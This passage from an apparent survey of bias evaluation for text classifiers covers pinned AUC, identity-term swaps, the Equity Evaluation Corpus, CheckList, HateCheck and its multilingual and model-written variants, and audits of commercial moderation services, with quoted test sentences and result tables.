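Equality difference requires a threshold, and the AUC within a subgroup can stay high even when the subgroup's scores are shifted. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed the pinned AUC, which is the AUC on the sentences containing one term combined with an equally large random sample from the whole test set. In their simulation, comments with the word "short" scored too high, while those with "tall" and "average" did not. The AUC within each group was 0.93, but the pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two.

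*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the same team, explains why the metric fails on most real data. The pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, because the toxic and the harmless comment in each pair can each come from either the subgroup or the random sample. Each AUC is weighted by its number of pairs. If half of the comments are toxic for every term, each AUC has a weight of 25%. If the toxic share differs between terms, the weights change, and so does the pinned AUC, even though the classifier is the same.

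Deleting half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay" raised the pinned AUC for "gay" from 0.87 to 0.91 for the first version of Perspective API's classifier. The higher score suggests less bias, but the classifier was the same. The score rose because the deletion changed the mix of toxic and harmless sentences being compared. The bias appears mainly in pairs that match a harmless sentence about gay people with a toxic sentence from the random sample, and the share of these pairs fell from 25% to about 17%. The share of pairs that match a toxic sentence about gay people with a harmless sentence from the sample, which a classifier with this bias usually ranks correctly, rose from 25% to 34%.

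The distortion would be larger in Civil Comments, where raters found 28.4% of the comments about gay men or lesbians toxic, compared with 8% overall. At those rates, the pairs that reveal the bias would account for only about 10% of the pinned AUC. The metric would therefore tend to understate this kind of bias for the groups that attract the most abuse. It remains usable on balanced templates, but Borkan and colleagues replaced it with the Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs, which they report separately.

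### What a swap isolates

Real comments about gay people and about Christians differ in topic, length and tone as well as in the identity they mention. In a template everything else stays the same, so a difference in score must come from the term. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, treat each swap as a counterfactual question: what would the classifier have predicted if the comment had mentioned another identity? Their baseline toxicity classifier gave these scores:

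| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 |

The counterfactual token fairness gap measures the problem as the average absolute difference between a comment's score and its scores after each possible swap of the identity term. For "Some people are gay" and the four alternatives above, the differences are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so the gap is 0.78.

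The method also works on real comments that contain an identity term. On harmless forum comments of up to ten words, the baseline's average gap was 0.14, compared with 0.18 on harmless template sentences. Conversation AI's code includes a similar test, which replaces identity terms in Wikipedia comments with randomly chosen ones and checks whether the classifier performs worse.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models as hate speech classifiers on HateCheck, a suite of test sentences that includes 421 templates, each filled in for the same seven groups. On the full suite, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the templates alone, its false positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other six groups. Much of the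 original gap came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which the suite contains only for some groups.

Two of the models also missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. The worse model's explanation for missing "I really can't stand women like you" was that it expressed personal dislike, but the model classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gaps narrowed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

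Passing a swap test does not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose comments about Muslims are mostly about immigration and comments about Christians are mostly about schools. A classifier that ignores identity terms but handles immigration badly would give the same score after every swap, yet make more mistakes on the comments that mention Muslims. Conversely, Garg and colleagues note that a classifier can have equal error rates on real comments and still react to a swap.

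### When a swap changes the correct answer

"That's so gay" uses an identity as an insult, while "That's so straight" usually doesn't. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier that gives both sentences the same score is wrong about at least one of them. Changing the identity term can also turn a harmless comment into a harmful one, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

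Templates avoid this problem if their wording is toxic or harmless whichever identity term is used. For real comments, Garg and colleagues expect, as a rule of thumb, that asymmetric pairs will be rarer when the original comment is harmless, because few swaps will turn it into an attack. A toxic comment may depend on a stereotype about one group and lose its force when the term changes. Garg and colleagues therefore analyse harmless comments separately and focus mainly on them.

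Researchers tested training a classifier to ignore identity swaps by adding a penalty for score differences between a comment and its swapped version. With the largest penalty, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.14. The classifier's overall AUC hardly changed, but among toxic comments with identity terms, it missed 83 that the baseline caught and caught only 20 that the baseline missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that swapping the identity term could change whether the comment was toxic. None of the 20 did.

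A cruder remedy replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. This reduces the gap to exactly zero for those terms, but the resulting classifier gave both sentences a score of 0.61, so it would flag both at a threshold of 0.5. For identity terms missing from the list, the gap was 0.090, almost the same as the baseline's 0.091.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Sentiment analysis systems estimate how positive a text is or how strongly it expresses an emotion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the Equity Evaluation Corpus to test whether the person mentioned affects the estimate. Its 8,640 sentences come from 11 templates. Seven have slots for a person and an emotion word, such as "[person] feels [emotion]". The other four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market".

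Each template refers to a person by one of 60 names or phrases. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of male or female with African American or European American. The other 20 form pairs such as "my daughter" and "my son". The seven emotional templates each take 20 emotion words, which gives 8,400 sentences (7 × 20 × 60), and the four neutral templates add 240 (4 × 60).

Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus as a second test set in a 2018 competition, in which 50 teams submitted 219 systems that rated tweets for sentiment or for one of four emotions. The teams had to run their systems on this set but learned its purpose only afterwards, so they could not tune their systems to pass. For each system, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 pairs of averages over names for race. They tested whether the average difference was zero, using a significance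 level of 0.05/438 to correct for running 438 tests.

| Rating | Gender: no significant difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | Race: no significant difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
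| Positive sentiment | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Of the 219 systems, 167 showed a significant gender difference and 186 showed a significant racial one. The racial pattern was more consistent. Most systems rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and sentences with European American names as more joyful and positive.

Most of the differences were small. In the systems with significant gender differences, the average difference was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a single pair could differ by as much as 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether differences of 0.03 matter in practice, which depends on the application.

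Systems with no significant gender difference could still be sensitive to gender. On the four emotions, their scores changed by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average when the gender changed, more than the scores of systems with a significant difference. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of these systems also rated real tweets poorly.

A name identifies a group less precisely than an identity term does, because it also suggests other things about a person. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked six language models to complete sentences with one of two first names. The models tended to choose names that were white, older, more popular and less stereotypically male, and race had the weakest effect of the four. A difference in results between "Lakisha" and "Amanda" could therefore partly reflect how common the names are.

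### Rewording the templates

According to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), researchers frequently use the Equity Evaluation Corpus to test sentiment and toxicity classifiers. The corpus has thousands of sentences, but they come from a few templates, so their wording varies little. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote the seven emotional templates in 40 ways that kept roughly the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They then tested one sentiment classifier for gender bias on each version. In 13 of the 40 cases, the result differed from the original template's: nine no longer showed a significant bias, three showed a new one, and one showed a bias in the opposite direction.

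Seshadri and colleagues also reworded five toxicity templates from a later version of Jigsaw's test set. For their classifier, the false positive equality difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78, or 25%, while the false negative equality difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77. Rewording changed the false positive figure almost as much as Jigsaw's mitigation had. The mitigation result still holds, because Dixon and colleagues tested all three versions of their classifier on the same sentences, but other wording could have made the improvement look larger or smaller. A single template, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]", supplied about 95% of the sentences in the test set that Seshadri and colleagues used, so it largely determined the totals.

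Rewording can also reveal whether a developer has trained a model to pass a published test. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked language models to rate the people of different places on qualities such as intelligence, then retested two of the models with four variants of the prompt. Neither was less biased on the original wording. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, had a bias score near zero because it rated almost every place close to 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.9. Its ratings still differed slightly, and in all but one of the comparisons it tended to rate people as less intelligent where infant mortality was higher.

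## Challenge sets that test ability and bias together

The template sets described so far vary the identity term and little else. A multipurpose challenge set also varies the ability it tests. Its writers list the abilities a classifier needs, such as recognising that "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and write cases about several groups for each ability. The cases form a grid with abilities as rows and groups as columns. Averaging a row measures whether the classifier has that ability, and comparing the groups within the row measures whether it has the ability equally for every group.

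### CheckList

The design comes from software engineering, where testers often check a program's output on chosen inputs without looking at its code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this practice to language models and called the method CheckList. Testers fill in a table whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not raise the sentiment score. The last two types don't require knowing the correct answers, so testers can run them on unlabelled text.

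Ribeiro and colleagues test fairness alongside other language abilities. Sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral every time. A research model rated such sentences negative if they contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian" and positive if they contained "Asian" or "straight". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the commercial services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". The same services misclassified at least 90% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

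Bias can also turn up in a row meant for another ability. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading comprehension model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor:

| Profession | Person who does not have it | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Man | 89.1% |
| Doctor | Woman | 3.2% |
| Secretary | Man | 4.0% |
| Secretary | Woman | 60.5% |

The model named the man as the doctor at least 89% of the time, no matter who the doctor was in the sentence. With equal numbers of each kind of sentence, it would be wrong 39% of the time, and a tester who saw only that figure would miss this pattern and conclude that the model was bad at negation.

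The list of abilities is useful on its own. In a trial with 18 practitioners, those given the list and template-making tools found an average of 6.2 bugs worth fixing in two hours, compared with 2.2 for those given neither.

### Building HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) applied the design to hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. To find out what classifiers get wrong, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that work on online hate. Most interviewees had been targets of it themselves. Several worried that filters flag counter-speech, in which people quote or mention a hateful remark to condemn it.

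They drew up 59 candidate functions from the interviews and the research, each the ability to classify one kind of content correctly. They kept 29, dropping functions that involve images, other languages or context beyond a single text, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as hateful jokes. The remaining cases have clear answers, but the selection leaves out much of what human moderators find difficult.

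Each function has its own functional test. Eighteen tests contain hateful cases and 11 contain harmless cases that resemble them:

| Hateful | Harmless contrast |
|---|---|
| I hate [group] | I love [group] |
| [group] lives do not matter | No [group] deserves to die |
| [group] are scum | Statements like "[group] are scum" are deeply hurtful |

The contrasts are necessary because every case in a functional test has the same correct answer, so a classifier can pass by always giving that answer. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, was right on 96.2% of the suite's negated hate cases, which are harmless sentences like "No [group] deserves to die". It was right on only 2.9% of hateful sentences like "[group] lives do not matter", because it flagged few sentences of any kind.

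Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. The templates cover women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators then judged each case, and for 22 cases fewer than four agreed with the intended answer. To keep the number of cases equal across groups, Röttger and colleagues deleted these and every other case from the same templates, 173 in all. That left 3,728 cases, of which 2,947 come from the 421 templates shared by all seven groups.

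### Equal accuracy and shared failure

In December 2020 and January 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested SiftNinja, Perspective API and two classifiers built on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to specific tasks. The two BERT classifiers differed in the collection of tweets used to train them. For Perspective, they used its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 50%. These are the accuracies on the 421 shared templates, in per cent:

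| Group | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

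The first BERT classifier made about twice as many mistakes on cases about women as on cases about any other group, while the second did worst on cases about disabled people. Since both have the same architecture, the training tweets probably account for most of the difference.

Perspective looks fair and reasonably accurate, but a filter that flagged every sentence would be only about three points less accurate. Wang and Song count 325 hateful templates and 96 harmless ones among the 421, so that filter would score 77.2% for every group. A filter that flagged nothing would score 22.8%, close to SiftNinja's results.

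The functional tests show where Perspective makes mistakes. It caught every direct threat, but it was right on only 15.6% of the cases that quote hate to condemn it and 3.8% of the cases of negated hate. That 3.8% is 5 of 133 cases, which are split evenly among seven groups. Even if all five correct answers concerned the same group, Perspective would have been wrong on 14 of that group's 19 cases and on every case about the other six. A comparison between groups can't detect this failure, because accuracy is low for every group.

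A classifier that fails equally often on text about each group may still affect some writers more than others. Perspective correctly classified only 28.4% of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility. Röttger and colleagues point out that these errors penalise the communities that hate speech commonly targets. Members of those communities probably also write more counter-speech than other people.

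HateCheck is also too small to compare groups on a single ability. Most functional tests have about 20 cases per group. If a classifier were right about 80% of the time, the margin of error for a gap between two groups would be 25 points, treating the cases as independent random samples. Using the same templates for every group can narrow that margin, but only large gaps would be detectable.

### Other languages

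*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases in total. Native speakers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. Inserting a group's name into a template is harder in some of these languages, such as German, where articles and nouns change form with gender, number and grammatical case.

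Each language's test suite covers seven groups chosen to suit its culture. Women appear in all ten suites, but lower-caste people appear only in the Hindi one. This makes each suite more relevant locally, but the group a classifier treats worst in Hindi may have no counterpart in Polish. The suites also omit reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so they cannot test for one of the clearest harms found in English.

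The researchers tested a multilingual model trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. On negated hate, its accuracy ranged from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy was at most 36% even in the three languages it was trained on.

### Training on the test suite

A developer whose classifier fails HateCheck might train it on the suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tried this with BERT classifiers in *Checking HateCheck*. They left one functional test, one identity group, or one class of related tests (such as all those on negation) out of the training data at a time, to see whether the classifiers learned anything general.

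Accuracy rose on functional tests and groups that the classifiers had not seen in training. It rose most for unseen groups, probably because their cases come from the same templates as the other groups' cases. Accuracy on unseen classes did not change significantly, so a classifier trained on sentences with slurs and threats had not learned to handle negation.

The classifiers became significantly worse on real tweets after training on HateCheck. One tweet was a polite request for a scholarship, written with a space after every letter. A classifier gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before the training and 1% afterwards. The likely reason is that HateCheck contains 173 cases with extra spaces between letters, all of them hateful, because they test whether a filter can detect disguised hate. The spacing is an artifact of the challenge set. It does no harm in a test, but a classifier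 trained on the set learns to associate spaced-out letters with hate.

Training on HateCheck also brought gains, such as a classifier learning to recognise a hateful tweet about men, a group that HateCheck doesn't cover. But developers who train a classifier on a public suite can no longer use that suite to test the classifier's abilities. They need new test cases, as well as real data to detect the kind of damage that Luz de Araujo and Roth found.

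### Test cases written by language models

Language models can generate new test cases with little human effort. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used them this way, aiming for more varied cases than HateCheck's, whose short sentences are unlike much online writing. They also objected that filling the same template for every group misses hate specific to particular groups, such as claims that immigrants are criminals.

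GPT-3.5 was asked for 40 messages for each combination of group and function, excluding the spelling tests. A second model then checked whether each message tested its intended function. For negated hate, the message had to contain a negation and become hateful once the negating words were removed. The checks reduced the set from 5,874 messages to 4,731.

Some unsuitable cases remained in HateCheck. The test for harmless words that resemble slurs includes "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" Another case, a call for all heterosexuals to be "eradicated", is labelled as non-hateful abuse of an unprotected group, although HateCheck's definition of hate speech includes sexual orientation as a protected characteristic.

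The greater realism also makes groups harder to compare. Messages about women and about Muslims now differ in wording and theme, so a gap in accuracy no longer shows the effect of the identity term alone. The checking model makes comparison harder still, because it rejected 26% of the messages about women but only 9% of those about Black people. GPT-3.5 may have written worse messages about women, or the checking model may be worse at recognising hate against them. If the checking model is worse, the messages that survived would be the more obvious ones, and the test would overstate how well a classifier detects hate against women.

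*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written test cases with cases made from translated templates in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers judged 72% of a sample of the model-written cases to be of high quality, compared with at least 83% of the template cases. The model-written cases often didn't test the intended function, and in Indonesian only 47% did. Local experts used national laws to choose which groups to include, so people living with HIV appear in the Philippine and Vietnamese suites but not in the Indonesian or Thai ones.

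Ng and colleagues also tested 12 language models as classifiers on the translated cases. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, did best in all four languages, with F1 scores from 80% in Thai to 89% in Indonesian. Across the models, accuracy was lowest on counter-speech, and negated hate was also difficult.

### Commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Perspective, between March and August 2024. It used existing datasets instead of functional tests. Here are the error rates on Civil Comments and on Toxigen, where much of the hate is implied:

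| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: toxic texts missed | Toxigen: harmless texts flagged | Toxigen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in Toxigen. Its AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them but also raised more false alarms. Its good result on Civil Comments is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because Jigsaw produced both the classifier and the labels. Hartmann and colleagues argue that agreement between the two mostly shows that the classifier reproduces Jigsaw's way of labelling.

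Some services failed almost completely to distinguish hateful from harmless texts about particular groups. Toxigen's sample had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

The audit also swapped identity terms in template sentences and in real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of every service, and OpenAI's service reacted least to swaps overall. For Google's service, the two kinds of test disagreed. It was poor at separating hateful from harmless texts about Muslims, with a pinned AUC between 0.42 and 0.57, yet swapping in terms for Muslims had no large effect. The auditors suggest that it may react to related words, such as "Islam", that the swaps did not include. (The pinned AUC is reasonably safe here, because the auditors used equal numbers of hateful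 and harmless texts for each group.)

Two of the auditors read a sample of the errors to work out their causes. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, which confirms that the problem HateCheck found still existed in 2024. These percentages don't measure how often the services misclassified counter-speech, because they also depend on how much of it the datasets contain.

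*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier test of hate speech detectors, using new texts written by language models. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. All but one of the detectors had the same problem. They might share a bias, but because the problem was absent from the original results, the new texts or their labels could also be the cause.

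According to its sunset notice, Perspective API operates until the end of 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February. The HateCheck results from 2020 may no longer describe the current version, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic ones. Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers will be able to recalculate bias metrics from these scores, but they won't be able to test Perspective on new sentences.

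The possible replacements have similar problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can update the latest model in its moderation service without changing the model's name. Other models, such as Llama Guard, use a written policy to define harmful content. This lets a site set its own rules, but two audits of the same model may measure different things.

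### Language models as classifiers

General-purpose language models now do far better on HateCheck than the classifiers of 2020. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020.

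Scores this high can still hide a large difference between groups. Hy4, the model with the 8.3-point gap in missed hate against women, missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about them, which lowers its balanced accuracy by only 0.6 points. In 22 of the 30 cases, Hy4's explanation described the remark as personal or not aimed at women as a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group and Hy4 flagged it. These explanations may not show how the model reached its answers, but they suggest what a developer could investigate.

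Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech caused Hy4 to miss hate against immigrants that it had caught before. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 classified these cases as not hateful on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. The gap between its miss rates for immigrants and for other groups rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points.

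Counter-speech is much less of a problem for classifiers than it was, but they still get some of it wrong. MiniMax correctly classified 84.4% of the cases that quote hate to condemn it. Its errors were spread evenly across the groups, so comparing groups would not reveal this failure either.

Some of the remaining errors may simply reflect how HateCheck defines hate. All four models gave the wrong answer on 26 cases, compared with about three expected if their mistakes were independent. In 24 of these, the abuse was not aimed at a protected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such remarks non-hateful, but the models' answer would be more useful to a site whose policy is to remove all abuse.

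HateCheck has been public for years, so these models' training data may have included its cases, and their high accuracy could partly reflect memorization. If so, the gap for women would be more striking, because it remained even though the models had been trained on the answers.

Results from other tests differ on how well classifiers protect women. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight language models and found much weaker detection overall. The average AUC was lowest for hate against women, at 0.57, and highest for hate against LGBTQ+ people, at 0.69. But in *Lost in Moderation*, the commercial services were consistently most accurate on texts about women. The two studies used different systems and different data, and either could explain the disagreement. HateCheck's templates use the same words for every group, whereas real abuse of women may contain more of the explicit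 language that filters catch easily.

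## How far challenge-set results carry over to real data

If a challenge set could replace annotated real data, evaluators would avoid most of the cost of measuring bias. Borkan and colleagues tested whether it could by scoring an early and a later version of Perspective's toxicity classifier on both the 77,000 template sentences and the identity-annotated comments in Civil Comments. Jigsaw had trained the later version with extra harmless passages about frequently attacked identities.

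### The same classifiers on templates and comments

The remedy appears clearly successful on templates. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless sentences with the term often score higher than toxic ones without it. The Negative AEG, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5, is positive if harmless sentences with the term tend to score higher than other harmless sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, early | BPSN AUC, later | Negative AEG, early | Negative AEG, later |
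|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The early version's AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" is worse than guessing. The last two columns show that the remedy helped less than the AUCs suggest. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence without it in about 97% of pairs. The scores of harmless sentences with "gay" had fallen only far enough to stay below those of most toxic sentences.

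Among real comments, only those under 100 characters showed a clear improvement, and the overall results hardly changed. The template sentences are also short, so they tested the remedy on the lengths of text where it worked best.

Real comments also revealed more bias overall, with lower AUCs and more variation between groups. A likely reason is that the toxic templates are blatant. Suppose a filter adds 0.3 to the score of every text that mentions gay people, which raises a harmless one from 0.1 to 0.4. An insult like "I hate all [term]" might score 0.95, so it still ranks above the harmless text. A sarcastic insult in a real comment might score only 0.35 and rank below the harmless text.

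Borkan and colleagues report that the terms with the worst results on templates match the groups with the worst results on real comments. The match is close for gay people but weaker for Black and Jewish people, the other two groups with the strongest bias on real comments. On templates, the term "black" had a nearly perfect BPSN AUC, and "Jewish" was not among the 20 lowest-scoring terms. However, the Negative AEG for "black" got worse in the later version, which was a sign of possible bias.

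On real comments, as on the templates, the classifier tended to score harmless mentions of identity too high, and gay people were among the worst affected. The size of the improvement seen on the templates does not carry over to real comments, and neither does the reassuring result for Black people. Borkan and colleagues conclude that templates are best at revealing very large differences tied to specific words.

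### Random tweets

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for HateCheck, a suite of functional tests for hate speech. It sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, two small language models and a range of open-source classifiers. They measured average precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, summarised across all thresholds. It averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing hate speech datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. They conclude that functional tests and existing datasets greatly overestimate performance in real use.

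Much of this gap may arise because hate is far more common in HateCheck than in the tweets. About 69% of the cases in the English HateCheck are hateful, so even random scores would give an average precision of about 69% there, compared with 0.7% on the tweets. If a filter caught 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 5% of the others in both datasets, 97% of the texts it flagged in HateCheck would be hateful, but only 10% of those it flagged among the tweets. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that classifiers recognise hate less well in real tweets, though a site still can't use HateCheck to predict how many of the posts it removes will be harmless.

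Challenge sets also differ from real data in their mix of content. In HateCheck, 65 of the 3,728 cases are abuse aimed at individuals for reasons unrelated to a group. On Twitter, offensive posts that were not hateful outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 to one, depending on the language. These offensive posts made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest in each sample. A weakness that lowers a classifier's HateCheck score only slightly can therefore cause many of its errors on real data.

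HateCheck also does not treat politics as a protected characteristic, and it labels "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful. Tonneau and colleagues give "Greens are vermin" as an example of hate, so a classifier that follows HateCheck's definition will miss some tweets that they label hateful. Political hate was overrepresented among the tweets that the best classifiers missed in 10 of the 12 samples, and hate based on gender in seven. Political hate's share of all hate was highest in the German sample, at 66%.

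Random samples are poorly suited to comparing groups because they contain few hateful tweets about each one. The Kenyan sample has 31 hateful tweets and the Indian sample 430, divided among all the targets. HateCheck has more than 300 hateful cases for each of its seven groups. Representative data can show which kinds of hate matter most on a platform, but an evaluator needs a larger, targeted collection to measure differences between groups.

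### What a pass establishes

Röttger and colleagues write that HateCheck has "negative predictive power". Failing a functional test reveals a weakness in a classifier, but a classifier that passes may still lack the general ability, since passing only rules out that weakness on the cases tested. They therefore describe HateCheck as "a complement to rather than a substitute for" evaluation on real hate speech held out from training.

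Challenge-set results may not carry over to real data partly because they rest on few cases. Most of HateCheck's functional tests have about 20 cases per group. A classifier that gets 10% of such cases wrong would have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, if its errors were independent. Adding more sentences from the same templates would narrow this uncertainty, but only for sentences like the templates. Röttger and colleagues note that HateCheck lacks hate that targets people for several characteristics at once, and complex statements such as ones that combine slurs with profanity. One person they interviewed described receiving abuse "that is racialised and gendered" as a Black woman.

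Contamination further weakens a pass as evidence, because a language model trained on HateCheck's public cases may answer from memory. Contamination is much less likely to explain a failure. Few studies have directly measured its effect on bias tests. The rewording test in *Seeing Is Locating* found no sign of contamination in two models, but this is little evidence about other models or tests.

How much a challenge-set failure matters depends partly on how often that kind of text appears where the classifier is used. If a filter misjudges negated hate but almost nobody on a site writes it, fixing the problem will help few users. Only data from the site can show how common negated hate is there.

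### Results that depend on wording

A bias score from templates can also reflect arbitrary choices of wording. Seshadri and colleagues reworded templates and changed the result in 13 of 40 sentiment tests. They found larger swings in language models that fill in missing words, where they measured the share of negative traits a model associated more strongly with men than with women. The share was 21% with the template "[person] is [trait]", 71% when "is" was changed to "was", and 3% when it was changed to "can be described as".

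Rewording a template can also change which kind of error seems to need fixing. On one toxicity template, false positive rates varied more between identity terms (an equality difference of 3.71) than false negative rates did (1.91). Across the reworded versions, the false positive difference averaged 1.66 and the false negative difference 3.42. A developer who saw only the original would worry mainly about harmless sentences being flagged as toxic, although the reworded versions suggest worrying mainly about missed abuse.

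Developers often use bias benchmarks to choose between models, so it matters whether rewording the test sentences changes the ranking. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* using Winogender, a set of sentences that each mention two people and a pronoun. In one, an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay punctually from now on. The benchmark measures how often replacing "he" with "she" changes which person the model thinks the pronoun refers to. On the original sentences, the model SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA. Adding an adjective before the occupation ("the cruel engineer") reversed the order.

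Winogender may also measure model habits unrelated to occupations. A model might tend to link "she" to the nearest person, for example, and extra words change the distance between them. Running every model on the same sentences doesn't solve the problem, because each model reacts differently to a change of wording. "Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution", which introduced Winogender, warned that the benchmark could demonstrate bias but not prove its absence, yet developers later used it to compare models.

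Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing many wordings of each template and reporting the average and spread of the results. The toxicity test set that Seshadri and colleagues used has about 75,700 sentences, but they come from only five templates, so it is a small sample of possible wordings. On the largest template, the false positive equality difference was 7.52 with the original wording but averaged 5.65 across the rewordings, with a standard deviation of 1.98. Reporting the average and spread would at least prevent an evaluator from presenting the 7.52 as precise.

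### Test cases that do not measure bias

Sometimes the problem is the content of the test cases. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks made of paired sentences. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotype than to a contrasting sentence. WinoBias and Winogender test whether stereotypes about occupations affect how a system interprets pronouns. Four of the researchers inspected all 120 Winogender templates and 100 random pairs from each of the other datasets, and recorded every flaw they found.

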